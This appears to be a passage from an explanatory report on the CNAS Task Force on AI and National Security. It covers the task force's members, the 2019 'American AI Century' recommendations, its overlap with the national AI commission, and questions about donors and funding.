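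None of the 14 original members was a labor economist or came from a union either, although the future of work was among Scharre's aims. Heinz knew finance, and the executives knew their own industries. The lack of labor expertise may be one reason the future of work received so little attention after the launch.

Few members were critics of military AI, although there were more by 2021. Cussins Newman's institute had campaigned against autonomous weapons. The list also included Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly who works on the ethics of technology, and Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who has written about autonomous weapons. Neither list records the members' opinions, and some of the engineers may also have had doubts. But on Project Maven, the group heard from Work and Shanahan, and nobody presented the case of the Google employees who had protested.

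## How did it work, and what came of it?

The task force advised CNAS, and CNAS's own researchers wrote the reports. At the March 2018 briefing, Cebul of Defense News asked what the group would produce. Scharre replied that CNAS planned a series of AI reports for later that year and that the members would help inform them, according to CNAS's transcript. He had not decided whether the group would write something of its own. He said many think tanks do not make everyone on a task force "sign up to a list of consensus recommendations," and that CNAS wanted people with different views who could air them.

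Work also hoped the group would "ultimately make some recommendations" about how the country could use all its sources of innovation for national security.

Scharre's method avoided the bargaining that tends to reduce a group's text to what every member can accept. A defense executive and a privacy scholar could both take part without endorsing each other's opinions. But outsiders cannot tell what the members agreed on, or whether anyone objected to what CNAS eventually published.

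CNAS does not appear to have published dates, agendas or minutes for any task force meetings, or any report in the task force's own name. Its summary page, *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, mentions a podcast series but no meetings or reports. The best evidence that the members met comes from Scharre, who said in January 2020 that CNAS had brought them together "to deliberate on many of these topics." He did not say how often they met or who attended.

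Robert Work expected the task force to finish in 18 months, by September 2019, but by CNAS's dates it lasted about five years. CNAS has not explained the extension, but the reorganization of August 2021 suggests that the group was still active then, not just listed on a website.

### The early reports

Scharre and Horowitz wrote the first report after the launch, a primer on AI that CNAS published in June 2018. Much of it is a plain introduction to machine learning for officials. They explained, for example, that one program learned to play Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but that its developers had to train a separate version for each game. In the preface, Work said the primer provided the "intellectual vector" for the task force. He was describing a starting point for the members' discussions, so the primer is poor evidence of what they concluded.

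In July 2018 Horowitz, Scharre, Allen and three colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. By January 2020 Scharre counted six AI reports from the wider Initiative. He credited the task force with helping with CNAS's AI work in general, but named only the newest report.

### "The American AI Century"

That report, CNAS's *The American AI Century*, came out on December 17, 2019, three months after Work's 18 months ran out. It comes closest to the recommendations he had hoped for. Its lead authors, Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen, all worked in CNAS's technology program, and none had been on the research team that CNAS named at the launch. In his foreword, Work told readers who wanted a primer or a long argument to "look elsewhere."

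Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen made 25 recommendations on research, talent, theft of technology, hardware, norms, government readiness and standards. The most ambitious was to raise federal spending on AI research to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. That was about five times the fiscal 2020 budget, which they put at about $5 billion, excluding classified work. Some $4 billion of that budget was for defense.

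They called this "realistic and doable" because $25 billion was less than 19 percent of all federal research spending. That shows the government could have found the money, but not that AI researchers could have used so much so quickly. Their stronger argument for spending more was that federal research spending had fallen from about 1.2 percent of the economy in 1976 to around 0.7 percent in 2018, while the government was still the main funder of basic research.

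Their proposals on talent focused on immigration. At a public event on January 10, 2020, Lamberth said that the United States issued at most 85,000 H-1B visas a year, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, while applications had peaked at 236,000 in 2017 (CNAS, *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event*, 2020). The proposals would raise the limit and exempt people with advanced degrees from it. They also included a new program for foreign students on approved AI graduate courses. Graduates who promised to work in the field in the United States for ten years would get a green card valid with any employer.

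Riikonen spoke about the opposite risk, that some visitors come to steal technology. She wanted consular officials to be able to turn people away if they saw signs of espionage, such as funding from the Chinese government. She also warned that earlier efforts had led to false accusations against Asian American scientists.

The hardware proposals were the most directly aimed at China. They included restrictions by the United States and its allies on exports of the machines that make computer chips. The United States could not do this alone, because Japan, the Netherlands and others also led in making such equipment. The proposals also included domestic incentives for chip factories to update their machinery.

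### How much of it came from the task force?

At the January event, Scharre thanked the task force's members for having "helped contribute to this report." Work gave them more credit, saying the report came from "the AI Task Force and the AI group in the technology program," according to CNAS's transcript. The report's foreword, summary, introduction and conclusion do not mention the task force, so these two remarks are the main evidence that it contributed.

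Some of the recommendations, such as more visas and easier access to government datasets, resemble what Husain asked for at the launch. But many people in Washington held these views, and CNAS's researchers could have found them without a task force.

The 25 recommendations do not include Work's idea of a national AI agency, although he had wanted the members to discuss it. They do include a White House subcommittee on standards and a permanent effort to track AI progress abroad, but both are far smaller. Perhaps the members disliked the idea of an agency, or Work's own doubts about it had grown.

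The report did get attention from the White House. Lynne Parker, a former member of the task force, spoke at the January event as deputy chief technology officer of the United States. She congratulated CNAS and saw "so much synergy" with the administration's policy. She agreed that more money would help but did not endorse CNAS's figure of $25 billion. She said that a year earlier the government had not known what its agencies were spending on AI research, and that it had only just added up the non-defense part.

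The government almost certainly missed the target. *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. To make up the rest, the military would have had to spend nearly $22 billion, more than five times its unclassified total for 2020.

### The national commission

At the launch, Work had suggested an official commission on AI. Congress created one, the NSCAI, that same year through section 1051 of the annual defense act, according to NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists 15 commissioners, including Eric Schmidt as chair, Work, Moore and José-Marie Griffiths. Griffiths joined the task force in 2021, after the commission had delivered its final report.

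The evidence that the task force led to the commission is weak. Work had suggested a presidential body, whereas Congress created this one, and nothing public shows that its sponsors got the idea from him. The shared members do not prove much either. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had founded Project Maven, was an obvious choice with or without a task force. Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated Moore, according to NSCAI, and Work had been Mattis's deputy in 2017. The two men may therefore have owed their seats as much to the Pentagon as to CNAS.

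The two groups' ideas overlapped heavily. In its first interim report, in November 2019, the commission picked out research, military and intelligence uses, talent, protection of American technology and international cooperation. CNAS covered similar ground six weeks later and cited the commission's report, so in this case the commission may have influenced CNAS. President Trump's executive order of February 2019 had already dealt with research, training and standards.

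The best evidence that CNAS influenced the commission comes from Work. He told the January audience that the commission had deliberately made few recommendations so far because it wanted to give its final report to whichever administration was in office in March 2021. CNAS had no such reason to wait and could start talking to Congress. He also described "a lot of interaction" between the commission, Scharre's team and the White House. This shows that the groups were in contact, but in those remarks he gave no example of a proposal that had passed from CNAS to the commission. He also helped lead both groups, so he had some interest in seeing them as partners.

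The commission was a much larger undertaking. Its October 2020 report alone contains 66 recommendations and an appendix of draft legislation that Congress could use directly. But official standing did not guarantee results. The commission wanted non-defense AI research funding to reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025, and CSIS says the government spent about a fifth of that.

### Did SparkCognition pay?

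CNAS has not published a budget for the task force or said who paid for it. The question of funding matters most for Husain's company, SparkCognition, because Scharre thanked Husain as a "partner." That word can have a financial meaning at CNAS, which now runs a Corporate Partnership Program in which companies give money and, among other benefits, can interact with its research programs. But Scharre may equally have been thanking a colleague for his help.

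CNAS's donor lists do not settle whether SparkCognition paid for the task force. The company is not on the fiscal 2020 list of donors of $25,000 or more, as copied in *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website about nonprofits. It is also not among CNAS's supporters for October 2023 to September 2024. The relevant lists are those for fiscal 2018 and 2019, when the task force was starting. SparkCognition had sponsored the November 2017 summit, so it probably gave CNAS some money around then, but that is not evidence that it funded the task force.

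Work had a clearer tie. On July 1, 2019, while he was co-chair, he joined SparkCognition's advisory board. In the company's announcement, Husain called him a longtime friend, and Work said he looked forward to helping "bridge the relationship" between the Defense Department and the company (SparkCognition, 2019). The announcement does not say whether the position was paid. Five months later, Work wrote the foreword to a report recommending far more federal spending on AI, without mentioning the position. The report does not single out SparkCognition, and Work had been calling for such spending for years, but a line disclosing the position would have served readers better.

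### Donors with seats

Several other organizations both gave money to CNAS and had people on the task force. The table uses the fiscal 2020 list.

| Organization | When it had a seat | Gift to CNAS, fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2018 and 2021 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| DataRobot | 2021 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Georgetown University | 2021, through CSET | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Google | 2021 | $100,000–$249,999 |
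| Leidos | Before and in 2021 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Lockheed Martin | 2021 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Amazon Web Services | Between the two published lists | $50,000–$99,999 |
| BAE Systems | 2018 | $50,000–$99,999 |
| Booz Allen | 2021 | $50,000–$99,999 |
| Deloitte | 2021 | $50,000–$99,999 |

The seven companies in the table that had seats in August 2021 supplied at least eight of the 31 members. Their donations do not show that they bought those seats, because CNAS lists donors by gift size, not purpose, and a company that cares about AI policy has reason both to support a think tank and to send someone to its meetings. OpenAI had a seat in 2018 and 2021 but was not on the fiscal 2020 donor list.

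It is also hard to show that the donors shaped the advice. Google, Microsoft and Facebook gave money and stood to gain from more visas for engineers, and chip companies stood to gain from incentives for factories. But the advice also included restricting exports by Applied Materials, a donor that makes chip-manufacturing equipment.

### The criticism of 2021

In February 2021 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accused CNAS of repeatedly favoring its donors. According to the group's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), a 2018 CNAS report suggested that the Air Force buy 50 to 75 more B-21 bombers but did not disclose that the plane's maker, Northrop Grumman, was one of CNAS's largest donors. The group valued those sales at $33 billion to $49 billion. In a second case, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the rules on exporting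 military drones. CNAS then published some of the findings, including advice to loosen the restrictions, without mentioning the payment.

One of the two critics described CNAS's defense industry funding more broadly in *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). They had identified 29 defense companies among CNAS's donors. An earlier Center for International Policy review of 50 large think tanks found that CNAS received the most money from defense contractors between 2014 and 2019.

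Cole Stevens, who had moderated the task force's launch briefing, replied for CNAS. He pointed to its published donor list and said that CNAS takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres to" its policy on intellectual independence. Under that policy, CNAS keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its work, and its publications express only their authors' views. CNAS also names every donor of $250 or more once a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

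These are real safeguards, and many think tanks disclose less. But the complaint was that the bomber report did not tell readers who had paid CNAS, and an annual list elsewhere on the website does not fix that. Neither case was about AI, and the critics' press release does not mention the task force. Still, the two cases are a reason to ask who paid for the task force's work, a question CNAS has not answered.

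### Grants for work on AI

The most likely known source of the task force's funding is Carnegie Corporation of New York, which gave CNAS a two-year grant for a project on AI and international security in September 2018, six months after the launch. CNAS was to build "a community of experts" from universities, business and policy, and to develop recommendations, according to the foundation's *Center for a New American Security*. This fits the task force, although the foundation did not name it or give the amount of the grant.

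Later funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that supports AI work mainly because of the technology's potential dangers. It recommended $116,744 for Scharre's projects in October 2020, according to its *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. A grant of $101,187 followed in September 2021 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to prevent military AI from causing a conflict by mistake, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. The group was separate from the task force. Open Philanthropy also recommended $24,350 for planning new projects on AI governance.

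The grants then became much larger. The July 2022 grant was for $5,149,398 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Spread evenly, that is about $1.7 million a year, or roughly 16 percent of CNAS's 2022 spending. The descriptions of these grants do not name the task force.

### After 2023

CNAS gives 2023 as the task force's last year but does not give the month or explain why it ended. The group may no longer have been needed. The national commission had finished, and the large grant, which came about a year before the task force ended, had given CNAS the money to employ its own AI specialists. They may have replaced the outside advisers.

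CNAS continued and broadened its work on AI. In a March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) described a multi-year, CNAS-wide program on the risks and opportunities of AI. Depp worked on the AI Safety and Stability project. That April, CNAS (2025) released *Promethean Rivalry*, in which Bill Drexel considered how U.S.-China competition could affect the norms of war, the power of states, bioethics and the risk of catastrophe. In November, CNAS (2025) published another AI report, with contributions from Janet Egan, who studies how governments could use control over computing power to manage the risks of advanced systems.

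CNAS also planned unofficial dialogues, starting in 2021, between experts from nuclear-armed countries, with funding from Carnegie Corporation of New York. One goal was to draft language on keeping launch decisions under human control. A 2024 grant funded further talks with China and Russia, including work on a shared glossary of AI terms.

In June 2025, CNAS returned to federal research spending, the subject of the most expensive recommendation in 2019. Its experts advised the White House on research priorities in *Securing America's AI Future*. They estimated that American companies had invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese companies, but still saw a need for government money.

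Relations with the Pentagon worsened. According to InfluenceWatch, the Defense Department said in 2026 that it would limit its ties with several think tanks, including CNAS, and bar service members from certain fellowships and graduate programs starting in September. The AI program had other support by then. Good Ventures records a further grant of $8,324,325 over three years for AI policy and governance. InfluenceWatch dates the grant to 2025, so the money should last until about 2028.
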